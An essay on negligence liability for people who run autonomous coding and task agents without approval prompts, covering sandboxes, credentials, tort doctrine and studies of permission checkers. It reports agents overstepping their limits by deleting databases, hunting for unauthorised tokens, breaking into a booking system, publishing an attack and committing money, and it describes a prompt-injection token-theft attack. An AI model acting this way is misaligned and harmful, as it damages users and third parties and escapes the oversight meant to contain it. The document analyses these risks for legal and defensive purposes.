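# Standard of Care for People Who Run Autonomous AI Agents with Broad Permissions

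## Agents, permissions and the law of fault

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages, spending money or logging in to other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user text to act on, an agent acts directly, usually with the user's own access to files and accounts. Most agent products can request permission before a risky action, and most also let the user turn those requests off. In the United States, someone harmed when an agent running without them deletes a customer's records or publishes a false accusation would usually sue for negligence. Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Whether it was careless to run the agent without permission requests depends on a few technical settings that people often confuse.

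### From instruction to tool call

The model inside an agent only produces text, and a program around it turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programs of this kind for writing software.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code in which someone can work without disturbing the rest, and remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues share. The program passes the instruction to the model with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, here a command to list the remote branches. The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model selects branches by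 a pattern in their names and issues a second tool call, which deletes them.

A permission prompt, if there is one, appears between that second tool call and its execution. Anthropic's program first checks for a rule that denies the action, and blocks the call if it finds one. It then applies the permission mode, and some modes approve every call that reaches this step. Next it looks for a rule that allows the action. If none of these checks settles the call, it goes to the user, or to whatever code a developer has put in the user's place. The user may have meant to delete only the copies of the branches on their own machine. A prompt shows them the delete command before it runs, and they may notice the word "remote". Without a prompt, the program deletes the branches immediately and returns the result to the model, which continues working.

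Longer tasks repeat this loop many times. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how an agent breaks an instruction into subgoals, then makes a series of tool calls whose results can change those subgoals. Yao notes that the agent can depart from what the user meant at any step. A user who has turned off approval prompts makes most of their decisions before the first step, when they choose the task, settings and accounts.

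### Approval, isolation and access

Approval settings determine whether an agent stops to ask for permission. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts the agent's actions can reach. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems, and an agent can generally use any it can find.

Vendors treat approval and sandboxing as separate controls. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* defines the sandbox as what Codex can technically do and the approval policy as when Codex must ask before acting. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. A user can therefore run an agent with every approval prompt on and no sandbox, or the reverse.

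| Approval prompts | Sandbox | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | The project files inside the sandbox, plus anything outside it that the user approves by mistake |
| On | Off | Everything the user's account can reach, with the user's attention to each prompt as the only check |
| Off | On | Everything inside the sandbox, including any credentials there, plus every outside service that the network rules allow |
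| Off | Off | Everything the user's account can reach, with no check before an action runs |

Even with both protections on, the user does not see every action. The recommended Codex setup for folders under version control (which lets programmers restore earlier states of their code) combines the two. The agent edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access and needs approval to go further. The likely loss is the project, because a sandboxed command in Claude Code, for instance, can still delete the folder it works in.

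Prompts without a sandbox put all the weight on a person reading carefully, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them.

A sandbox for an agent that runs without permission prompts limits damage only as far as it restricts the agent's access to files and the network. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, considers file access easy to restrict and network access much harder. He is most concerned about prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with a web page disguised as a request for debugging help. An agent that read the page could follow its instructions, search the machine for access tokens and send them to an outside server. Willison argues that such theft requires private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside,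 so cutting off the network prevents it even when the agent follows the planted instructions.

Some sandboxes also let commands run outside them. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in the mode that skips all permission checks, the retry can go ahead without a prompt. Anthropic offers a strict setting that removes the retry. A user who turns off prompts without enabling that setting may think every command is sandboxed, when some can run with neither a sandbox nor a prompt.

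With neither protection, a mistaken command or a planted instruction can reach real files, saved keys, other projects and internal company services. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) details these risks. Docker has a commercial interest in publicizing them because it sells sandboxes, but agent vendors warn of the same risks.

Credentials affect the risk in all four rows of the table. Even an agent in a tight sandbox can destroy a company's live customer database if it holds a key to the database and the network rules let the request out. Agents also sometimes look for keys their users didn't intend them to use. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. One remedy is to keep keys away from the agent. The cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available while it sets up the environment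 and removes them before the agent starts work. Docker recommends throwaway credentials to reduce the same risk.

A record that the user turned off the approval prompts is therefore weak evidence of how much risk the user took. OpenAI suggests running Codex with both its approvals and its built-in sandbox disabled when the whole program runs inside a container that isolates it. Running the same command without that container, on an office laptop full of client files, is riskier. A court would need to know where the agent ran and which credentials it could reach.

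### The settings in current products

Auto-approve mode is a name for any setting that lets the agent act without permission prompts. Programmers call the extreme version "YOLO mode". Products differ in what, if anything, replaces the user's approval.

Claude Code has two such settings. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, also called `bypassPermissions` mode, disables prompts and safety checks for nearly all actions. A few actions still trigger a prompt or a refusal. For example, a command to delete the user's whole home directory triggers a prompt, unless the user disables it with another setting. Anthropic reserves the mode for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. The other setting, auto mode, sends riskier actions to a second AI model, which blocks those that appear to go beyond the user's request.

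When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default still asked before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Recent versions start in auto mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Someone who installs the product today without changing the settings therefore runs an agent without routine prompts, so it is hard to treat having the prompts off as a sign of unusual recklessness. It is easier to treat typing a flag with the word "dangerously" in it as such a sign.

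In Codex, `--ask-for-approval never` turns off approval prompts but leaves the sandbox unchanged. The flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, removes both. OpenAI uses the term "full access" only for this combination. Codex also has an automatic review option, in which a reviewing agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user. Many guides still mention an older flag, `--full-auto`, which OpenAI has deprecated.

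Docker lists the equivalents in other products as of September 2026: `--yolo` in Google's Gemini CLI, `--allow-all` or `--yolo` in GitHub Copilot CLI, and an "auto-run" setting in the Cursor editor.

### The parties and the elements of negligence

Three kinds of party matter when an agent causes harm. The user is the person or organisation that runs the agent and decides what it may access and do. The vendor supplies the agent product or the model inside it. A third party is anyone else who is harmed. Real cases are more complicated. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may fall on a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the person who gave it the task. One company can also be both user and vendor, as when an AI developer runs its own agents.

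The agent is not a party. Courts ask about the conduct of the people and companies around it, and a claimant in negligence has to establish four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of caution a reasonable person would have shown in the circumstances.
- Causation: the breach led to the harm, and the harm was of a kind close enough to the risk for the law to attribute it to the defendant.
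- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that negligence law compensates.

Suppose the deleted branches held a month's work by another firm on the same server. That firm would first have to show that the user owed it a duty of care. Then it would argue that a reasonable person would not have let an agent delete things from a shared server without review, on such a vague instruction and with a credential that allowed deletion. The user might dispute causation by arguing that an approval prompt would have made no difference, because they would have clicked "approve" anyway. Damage would also be an obstacle, because lost work is often a purely financial loss, and under the economic loss rule negligence law usually does not compensate financial loss unconnected to injury or property damage.

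In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), the retired judge Brian MacKenzie argues that these elements do not need to be reinvented for AI. In his view, courts can ask what developers, deployers and end users knew, what they should have known and which precautions a prudent person would have taken, and can then divide the fault among them. A claimant would have to show that someone's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, but would not have to explain the model's inner workings. On this account, the hard part is deciding what counts as careful when the practice is only a couple of years old.

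California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The statute covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system, as PYMNTS reports. Yao stresses that it does not settle how to divide responsibility between user and developer. A claimant must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

### The user as defendant and as claimant

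A user can be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over an agent, and is a possible defendant when the agent harms a third party. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. According to Yao, the operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to contribute code and to blog, and had not read the post before it was published. In Australia, a user wanted to attend a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another customer's spot, according to Axios. The other customer and the gym would both have a complaint, but it would hardly be worth litigating.

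A user harmed by their own agent may have a claim, usually against the vendor or another supplier. The founder of the software company PocketOS reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes to an agent asked to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

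A choice such as switching off the prompts is evidence of breach when a third party sues the user, and a reason to reduce or deny damages when the user sues someone else. Most US states apply comparative fault, which reduces damages by the claimant's share of the blame. A few keep contributory negligence, under which any fault by the claimant bars the claim. A defendant may also plead assumption of risk, meaning that the claimant knew of the danger and voluntarily accepted it.

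Some incidents harm both the user and other people. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao, drawing on a *New York Times* report, adds that he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman lost money through an agent he had chosen to leave unattended, and the organisers had a sponsor who could not pay.

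### No reported ruling yet

No court appears to have decided a negligence claim against anyone for running an agent in auto-approve mode. News and legal commentary up to early October 2026 report no such ruling, although an unpublished order or a private settlement might not appear in either.

Legal writers treat the question as open. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (April 2026), Abungu wrote that courts would soon have to decide how negligence law treats autonomous agents. That article deals with personal injury and mainly with developers as defendants, whereas the incidents above involve data, money and reputation. Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, calls the area "uncharted territory" and proposes shielding end users from negligence claims altogether. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests that negligence may be the wrong framework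 for vendors and users alike if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties.

The closest litigation is a public-interest nonprofit's California suit against a developer, OpenAI, over a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards and failed to control them. A judgment could offer useful guidance on supervising agents, but it would apply poorly to a small business or a hobbyist, who knows far less about the model than the company that built it. The dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, which has reached the Ninth Circuit, concerns computer-misuse law rather than negligence.

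Congress may legislate on developers' liability before any court rules on users' liability. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two proposals aimed at developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Under either proposal, the person who switched off the prompts would still be subject to ordinary negligence law.

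## To whom the user owes a duty of care

In a negligence case, a judge decides whether the user owed the claimant a duty of care. This is a question of law, and the judge usually decides it for a whole class of cases. If the case gets that far, a jury then decides whether this particular user was careless. A user who ran an agent with every protection off can therefore win before a jury considers their conduct, if the judge finds that they owed the claimant no duty.

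For agents, the answer depends mostly on the kind of loss. Negligence law protects bodies and physical property generously and money much less.

### Physical harm

The general American rule is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care (*Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*, section 7). Physical harm means injury to the body or damage to land or tangible property. A court can make an exception, but only for a class of cases and for a stated reason of principle or policy. Restatements are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow them but don't have to.

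A claimant does not need a contract or earlier dealings with the user. If an agent that runs a building's heating overrides a boiler's limits and starts a fire, the user's duty extends to tenants, visitors and the people next door. Starting the agent and giving it the controls is enough conduct by the user to create that duty, even though the agent overrode the limits. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* may eventually deal with AI more directly, but they were still a draft in June 2026.

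English law reaches the same result through *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A friend bought Mrs Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer that allegedly contained a decomposed snail, and the House of Lords let her sue the manufacturer although she had no contract with it. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can foresee are likely to injure their neighbours. By neighbours he meant anyone whom their conduct affects so closely that they ought to have that person in mind. English judges now start from the established categories of duty, which include careless acts that cause physical harm, and extend them by analogy, rather than using Lord Atkin's principle as a free-standing test.

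The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes legal statements on how English law applies to new technology, expects AI cases to go the same way. In its final statement on AI harms, it concluded that English law can largely cope without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* summarises the earlier draft as saying that an AI user who owed the injured party a duty may be liable if the user's actions fell short of it. That seems right, but in most agent cases the difficulty is in deciding whether the user owed a duty and fell short of it.

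### The economic loss rule

When an agent deletes files, leaks records or takes a website down, it usually injures nobody and damages no physical property. The economic loss rule then makes it harder for the claimant to recover damages for negligence.

A court first asks whether the claimant suffered injury to their own body or tangible property. If so, the ordinary duty applies, and the claimant can also recover the financial losses that follow from that injury. In the English case of *Spartan Steel v Martin*, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the profit on four more batches that it was unable to melt while the power was off, because that loss did not come from damage to anything it owned.

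People who lose money because somebody else's property was damaged generally cannot recover that loss in negligence. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it. The US Supreme Court rejected the charterer's claim against the dock. If an agent physically ruined one firm's server, that firm's customers would be in the charterer's position.

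Courts usually start from the rule that nobody has a duty to prevent a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report and a lender lost money by relying on it. Judge Cardozo denied the lender a negligence claim. An exception generally requires a special relationship between the claimant and the defendant, which can arise when the defendant invited the claimant to rely on its work. If the two have a contract, many American courts will limit the claimant to a claim under it.

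The main concern behind the rule is unlimited liability. This concern is reasonable for outages, since thousands of shops could lose sales if an agent takes a payment service offline for a morning. California's Supreme Court applied the same concern to a gas leak in 2019, when it rejected claims by local businesses that had lost trade after residents moved out. The concern is much less convincing when the agent has harmed one client whose name the user knew.

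### Is deleted data damaged property?

If deleted data counts as tangible property, the economic loss rule does not apply and the ordinary duty does. Several of the closest American decisions concern insurance policies, and they conflict. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that data and software were not tangible property. It compared losing them to forgetting a lock's combination, which makes the lock useless but does not damage it. In *NMS Services v. Hartford* (2003), the same court treated a former employee's erasure of company files as damage to the company's computers. A federal court in Arizona had gone further in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), holding that computers that lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage even though their circuits still worked.

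Those judges were interpreting the words of a policy, and a court hearing a negligence claim could ignore their interpretation. Outside insurance, New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a person can sue for conversion, the wrongful taking of someone's property, over electronic records. But conversion requires an intentional act, and the court limited its ruling to records that were no different from paper documents. By contrast, the English Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that nobody can physically possess a database.

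A claimant can still argue that deletion changes the physical state of a disk. But the disk works as well as before and often belongs to a cloud provider. A company that rents its storage cannot easily claim damage to its own machine, as the company in *NMS* could, and its position looks more like that of the charterer in *Robins*. In the United States the property argument is worth making, but relying on it alone would be risky.

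### Duties to protect other people's data

Claimants whose records were leaked have a better argument, that whoever collects personal data must guard it. In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had taken the Social Security numbers, bank details and other records of all 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre, and allegedly used them to file fraudulent tax returns. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim, fearing "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" and seeing no accepted standard of care for data security. The intermediate appeal court agreed, and saw no need to make employers spend more on security when nothing could prevent breaches altogether.

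The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed with both. The employer had required its staff to hand over the data and had stored it on an internet-connected system, allegedly without adequate encryption, firewalls or authentication. The court held that this conduct created a risk and that an existing duty therefore applied to these new facts. The thieves' crime did not remove that duty, because the employer should have realised that criminals might exploit such weaknesses. The economic loss rule did not bar the claim either. In Pennsylvania, that rule bars a negligence claim for purely financial loss only if the duty was created by a contract, in which case the claimant must sue in contract. The court ruled before any trial, so it had to assume that the employees' allegations were true.

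This reasoning fits agents well. A user who gives an agent customer records, an open network connection and no permission prompts has created a risk, and an outsider who extracts the records by prompt injection is like the thief. Vendors warn about this risk, which helps the claimant.

Courts in other states need not follow Pennsylvania. Ropes & Gray (2019) described *Dittman* as the first state supreme court decision to recognise such a duty, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2019) thought it could become an outlier. An Illinois appeal court had already declined to recognise one in *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), where a mailing disclosed the details of more than 1,700 former employees. The state legislature had required only notice of a disclosure, and the judges would not add a further duty. Georgia's Supreme Court also declined in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019),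 after a state employee accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers to about 1,000 people.

Other courts have since reached results similar to *Dittman*. A federal appeals court applying Georgia law let an employee's data-breach claim against an employer proceed in *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023). That same year, an Illinois appellate court held in *Flores v. Aon* that an amendment to the state's data statute had superseded *Cooney*. A user with customers in several states should assume that at least some of those customers can sue.

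In England the negligence claim is weaker and matters less. The High Court struck out such a claim in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), partly because data-protection legislation already imposed duties on the company. People whose data leaks can claim compensation under that legislation instead. The Taskforce's statement does not cover data protection, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes, so it is little help with the claim an English customer would most likely bring.

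### Abungu's categorical duty

Abungu discusses a different obstacle, the foreseeability test that judges in many states apply when deciding whether a duty exists. States differ on how specific the test should be. Oregon courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska do the same unless strong policy reasons count against it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer can argue that nobody could have predicted the particular failure and have the claim dismissed before a jury hears it.

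In Abungu's example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the family might lose because the scheduling error arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent and the hospital's data. Abungu would have courts treat a whole category of harm as foreseeable at the duty stage, namely any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant developer's agent. (Misalignment means that the agent's behaviour conflicts with what people intended.) The jury would still consider the particular harm when deciding carelessness and causation.

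The justification is that developers choose to build opaque, autonomous systems because such systems perform better, and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. This applies only partly to users, who did not choose to make the model opaque but did give it credentials and let it act without permission prompts. If a developer cannot claim that it did not expect the system to act autonomously, it is hard to see why a user who enabled that autonomy should be able to.

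The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably demanding and will not make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability still limits liability at later stages, and that compensating injured people is also a goal. This reply is reasonable, but the category is so wide that it would cover almost any injury by an agent, so in practice it creates a presumption of duty. A court that follows section 7 already presumes a duty without a special rule for AI.

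The bigger limitation is that claimants seldom struggle to show foreseeability. It is plainly foreseeable that an unsupervised agent with a database key might delete the database. The claimant's difficulty is that the loss is financial, and Abungu deliberately excludes purely economic loss, on the ground that tort law has long put bodily safety above money.

Ramakrishnan addresses the losses that Abungu omits. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and it defrauds a stranger. Under the orthodox rule, a developer who carelessly released that agent owes the stranger nothing. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, with perhaps narrower duties for others in the supply chain. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support. In that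 case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who committed fraud. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that he was a risk. A claimant might try the same argument against a user who kept an agent running after it had started searching for other people's passwords, though this would be a stretch because *Moore* was about a human employee.

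### Four harms

The following cases are hypothetical. In each of them the user ran the agent in auto-approve mode.

If a freelance programmer's agent erases a client's live database, the client's best claim in most of the United States, and possibly its only one, is for breach of contract. In England, since *Henderson v Merrett* (1994), a client can often sue a professional in both contract and negligence. If the agent also erases a stranger's database on the same server, the stranger has no contract with the programmer. It would have to argue that its data was tangible property, or that the programmer owed it an independent duty like the one in *Dittman*. Claims by businesses that lost sales because the client's service was down would almost certainly fail.

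If a shop's agent emails customers' records to the wrong people, the customers' negligence claim probably survives in Pennsylvania, although *Dittman* involved employees who had to hand over their data, not customers who chose to. In Georgia, *McConnell* weighs against the claim, because it involved nearly the same mistake made by a person. Even where a duty exists, negligence requires actual damage, so customers whose details have been used for fraud have a much stronger claim than those who only fear it. English customers would sue under the data-protection statute, which also covers distress.

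When an agent publishes a false accusation, as one allegedly did to a software maintainer in February 2026, the usual claim is defamation, which has its own fault rules. In the United States, a private person who sues over a matter of public concern must prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public official or public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness here means the defendant actually had serious doubts. This produces an odd result for unsupervised agents, because a user who never read the post can hardly have doubted it. A public figure would have to show that the user deliberately avoided learning the truth.

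Reframing a defamation claim as ordinary negligence is unlikely to help the claimant. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that some courts allow negligence claims for reputational harm, but not when they simply duplicate defamation claims. In England, a defamation claimant does not have to prove fault, only that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The user could argue that they reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but it is difficult to hold that belief about a statement they have not read.

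The strongest negligence claim arises when an agent disables a device that someone relies on for safety. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up the devices on a home network, and it disconnects an elderly relative's fall alarm. The relative falls and lies injured overnight. The user created a risk of bodily harm and so owes a duty under section 7 and under *Donoghue*. The relative can claim medical costs and compensation for the injury that the delay made worse. The remaining dispute would be over whether the user was careless and whether that carelessness caused the harm. If instead somebody notices the disconnected alarm the next morning, before anyone is hurt, and pays a technician to reconnect it, the user was just as careless, but the negligence claim probably fails because the technician's bill is a purely financial loss.

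## Weighing the cost of precautions against the risk

A claimant who has established a duty of care must next show breach. The law requires the precautions that a reasonable person would take, not the removal of every risk. A reasonable person weighs what a precaution costs against how much harm it is likely to prevent.

Against a user who ran an agent in auto-approve mode without a sandbox, the argument for breach has four premises:

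1. Serious harm to someone else was foreseeable.
2. A cheap precaution was available.
3. That precaution would have reduced the expected harm by more than it cost.
4. The user did not take it.

If all four are true, the user was in breach. The parties will mostly dispute whether the precaution was worth its cost, and the answer depends heavily on which precaution the claimant says the user should have taken.

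### Foreseeable harm and available precautions

Foreseeability is easy to establish. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, the harm had happened or someone had demonstrated an attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of those cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Anthropic's incident log includes attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

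These accounts can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But foreseeability at this stage requires only that a reasonable user would have had this kind of harm in mind, and after so many reports it is hard to argue that one would not have.

A sandbox is usually available too. Of the six popular coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor turn one on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in the VS Code editor include one that the user has to enable. OpenCode has none, though its user could run the whole program in a container. For most people the software is therefore free, and the burden is the time it takes to configure.

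Settings files and the command that started the agent will normally show whether the user had a sandbox. The case is more awkward if the user had one but agreed to rerun a failed command outside it. The claimant then has to challenge that one decision, which may have taken two seconds, rather than the whole set-up.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for whether a precaution was worth taking comes from an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 the attendant of a barge, the *Anna C*, went ashore and stayed away. Twenty-one hours later, while a tug's crew was moving barges nearby, the *Anna C* broke loose with five others. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's owner would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking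 itself if it had been careless in leaving her unattended.

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if B was less than P multiplied by L. Hand held that it was fair to require a bargee, or attendant, to be aboard during working hours in daylight unless he had an excuse for his absence. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, which he thought harbour custom might settle. He also remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Having to approve an agent's every command would confine its user in a similar way.

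Taken literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss. That makes sense only if the precaution removes the risk entirely, and few do. The better reading is marginal. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where P₀ is the probability of the loss without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it. This fits what Hand actually did. He considered one missing precaution, the attendant, and asked what difference it would have made. The attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored his protests. He could have called for help once she was leaking, so his absence counted only towards the sinking.

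Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* on physical and emotional harm lists the same three factors without putting them in a formula. English judges weigh them too. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), the Privy Council held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk when removing it is easy and costs nothing.

### A worked case

The figures in this example are illustrative. A freelance programmer, who owes a client a duty of care, runs an agent in auto-approve mode on a laptop that holds a key to the client's live database. Losing the database would cost the client $100,000, and the agent has a 1% chance of destroying it each year. A sandbox that keeps the key away from the agent would cost $300 a year in the programmer's time and cut that chance to 0.1%. The programmer could instead approve every action by hand, which would take ten minutes each working day, or 40 hours a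 year, and cost $3,200 at $80 an hour. That would cut the chance only to 0.6%, because people miss things.

| Precaution | At stake | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of loss | Expected saving | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | $100,000 database | $300 | 1% to 0.1% | $900 | Yes |
| Sandbox | $500 of replaceable data | $300 | 1% to 0.1% | $4.50 | No |
| Approving every action | $100,000 database | $3,200 | 1% to 0.6% | $400 | No |

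With the same settings, the programmer is negligent if the data is worth $100,000 but not if it is worth $500. Given these probabilities, the programmer must use the sandbox once the data is worth about $33,000, but must approve every action only once it is worth $800,000.

Using the marginal form can change the answer. Suppose approving every action cost only $700. Because the total expected loss is $1,000 a year, a programmer who switched the prompts off would be negligent under the literal formula. But the prompts would prevent only $400 of that loss, so under the marginal form the programmer would not have to spend $700 on them. The answer also depends on which precautions are already in place. With the sandbox running, the remaining expected loss is $100 a year, so the law could not require any further precaution that cost more than that.

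The user may therefore have breached the standard of care by running the agent without a sandbox, rather than by turning off approval prompts. If a claimant relies mainly on the missing prompts, the user can fairly answer that the burden of approving every action would have outweighed the benefit. That answer does not excuse the missing sandbox, and leaving out one worthwhile precaution is enough for a breach.

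### How much a permission prompt prevents

In the example, approving every action still leaves 60% of the risk. Is that too pessimistic?

Anthropic's finding that users accept 93% of prompts suggests inattention but can't prove it. Most requests are harmless, so a user who accepted 93% could in principle have caught every dangerous one. Researchers can get better evidence when they know in advance which actions are wrong. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Some participants allowed or denied each action, others saw only the actions the assistant was unsure about, and the rest wrote standing rules in advance. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno,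 Gao and colleagues, 2026), the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

The participants' real inboxes weren't at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. But people don't seem much more careful outside the laboratory. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read permission prompts carefully and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. That sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Yan's much larger one.

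Careful reading has limits too. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Auto-approval was involved in 80 reports, but the researchers could not tell how many people use it and how many review each prompt, so the larger number does not show that auto-approval is more dangerous.

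Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined an agent's request for permission depended on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access and were stricter about destructive actions and sensitive data. So a few permission prompts at serious moments may work much better than constant prompts.

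Suppose, again for illustration, that the programmer's agent asks for approval only before a command that touches the live database. This happens 30 times a year and takes a minute each time, so it costs $40. If it cuts the chance of loss from 1% to 0.7%, it reduces the expected loss by $300. Under the formula, leaving out this prompt is negligent, even though leaving out prompts in general is not. With a sandbox already in place, the same proportional cut would save $30, and the programmer could skip the prompt.

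### Automatic checkers

Many users now have a second AI model check the agent's actions instead of answering permission prompts themselves. Anthropic tested the checker in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated the action as one the user had approved. In one example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history.

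An independent test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) produced far worse results. It ran the permission checkers in three products on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had a list of what the agent was allowed to change. The checkers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). They also blocked between 10% and 37% of in-scope actions. Switching to a stronger checking model did not reliably help.

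The gap comes mostly from what the user had told the agent. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The two studies measure different things, and neither gives the yearly chance of a disaster.

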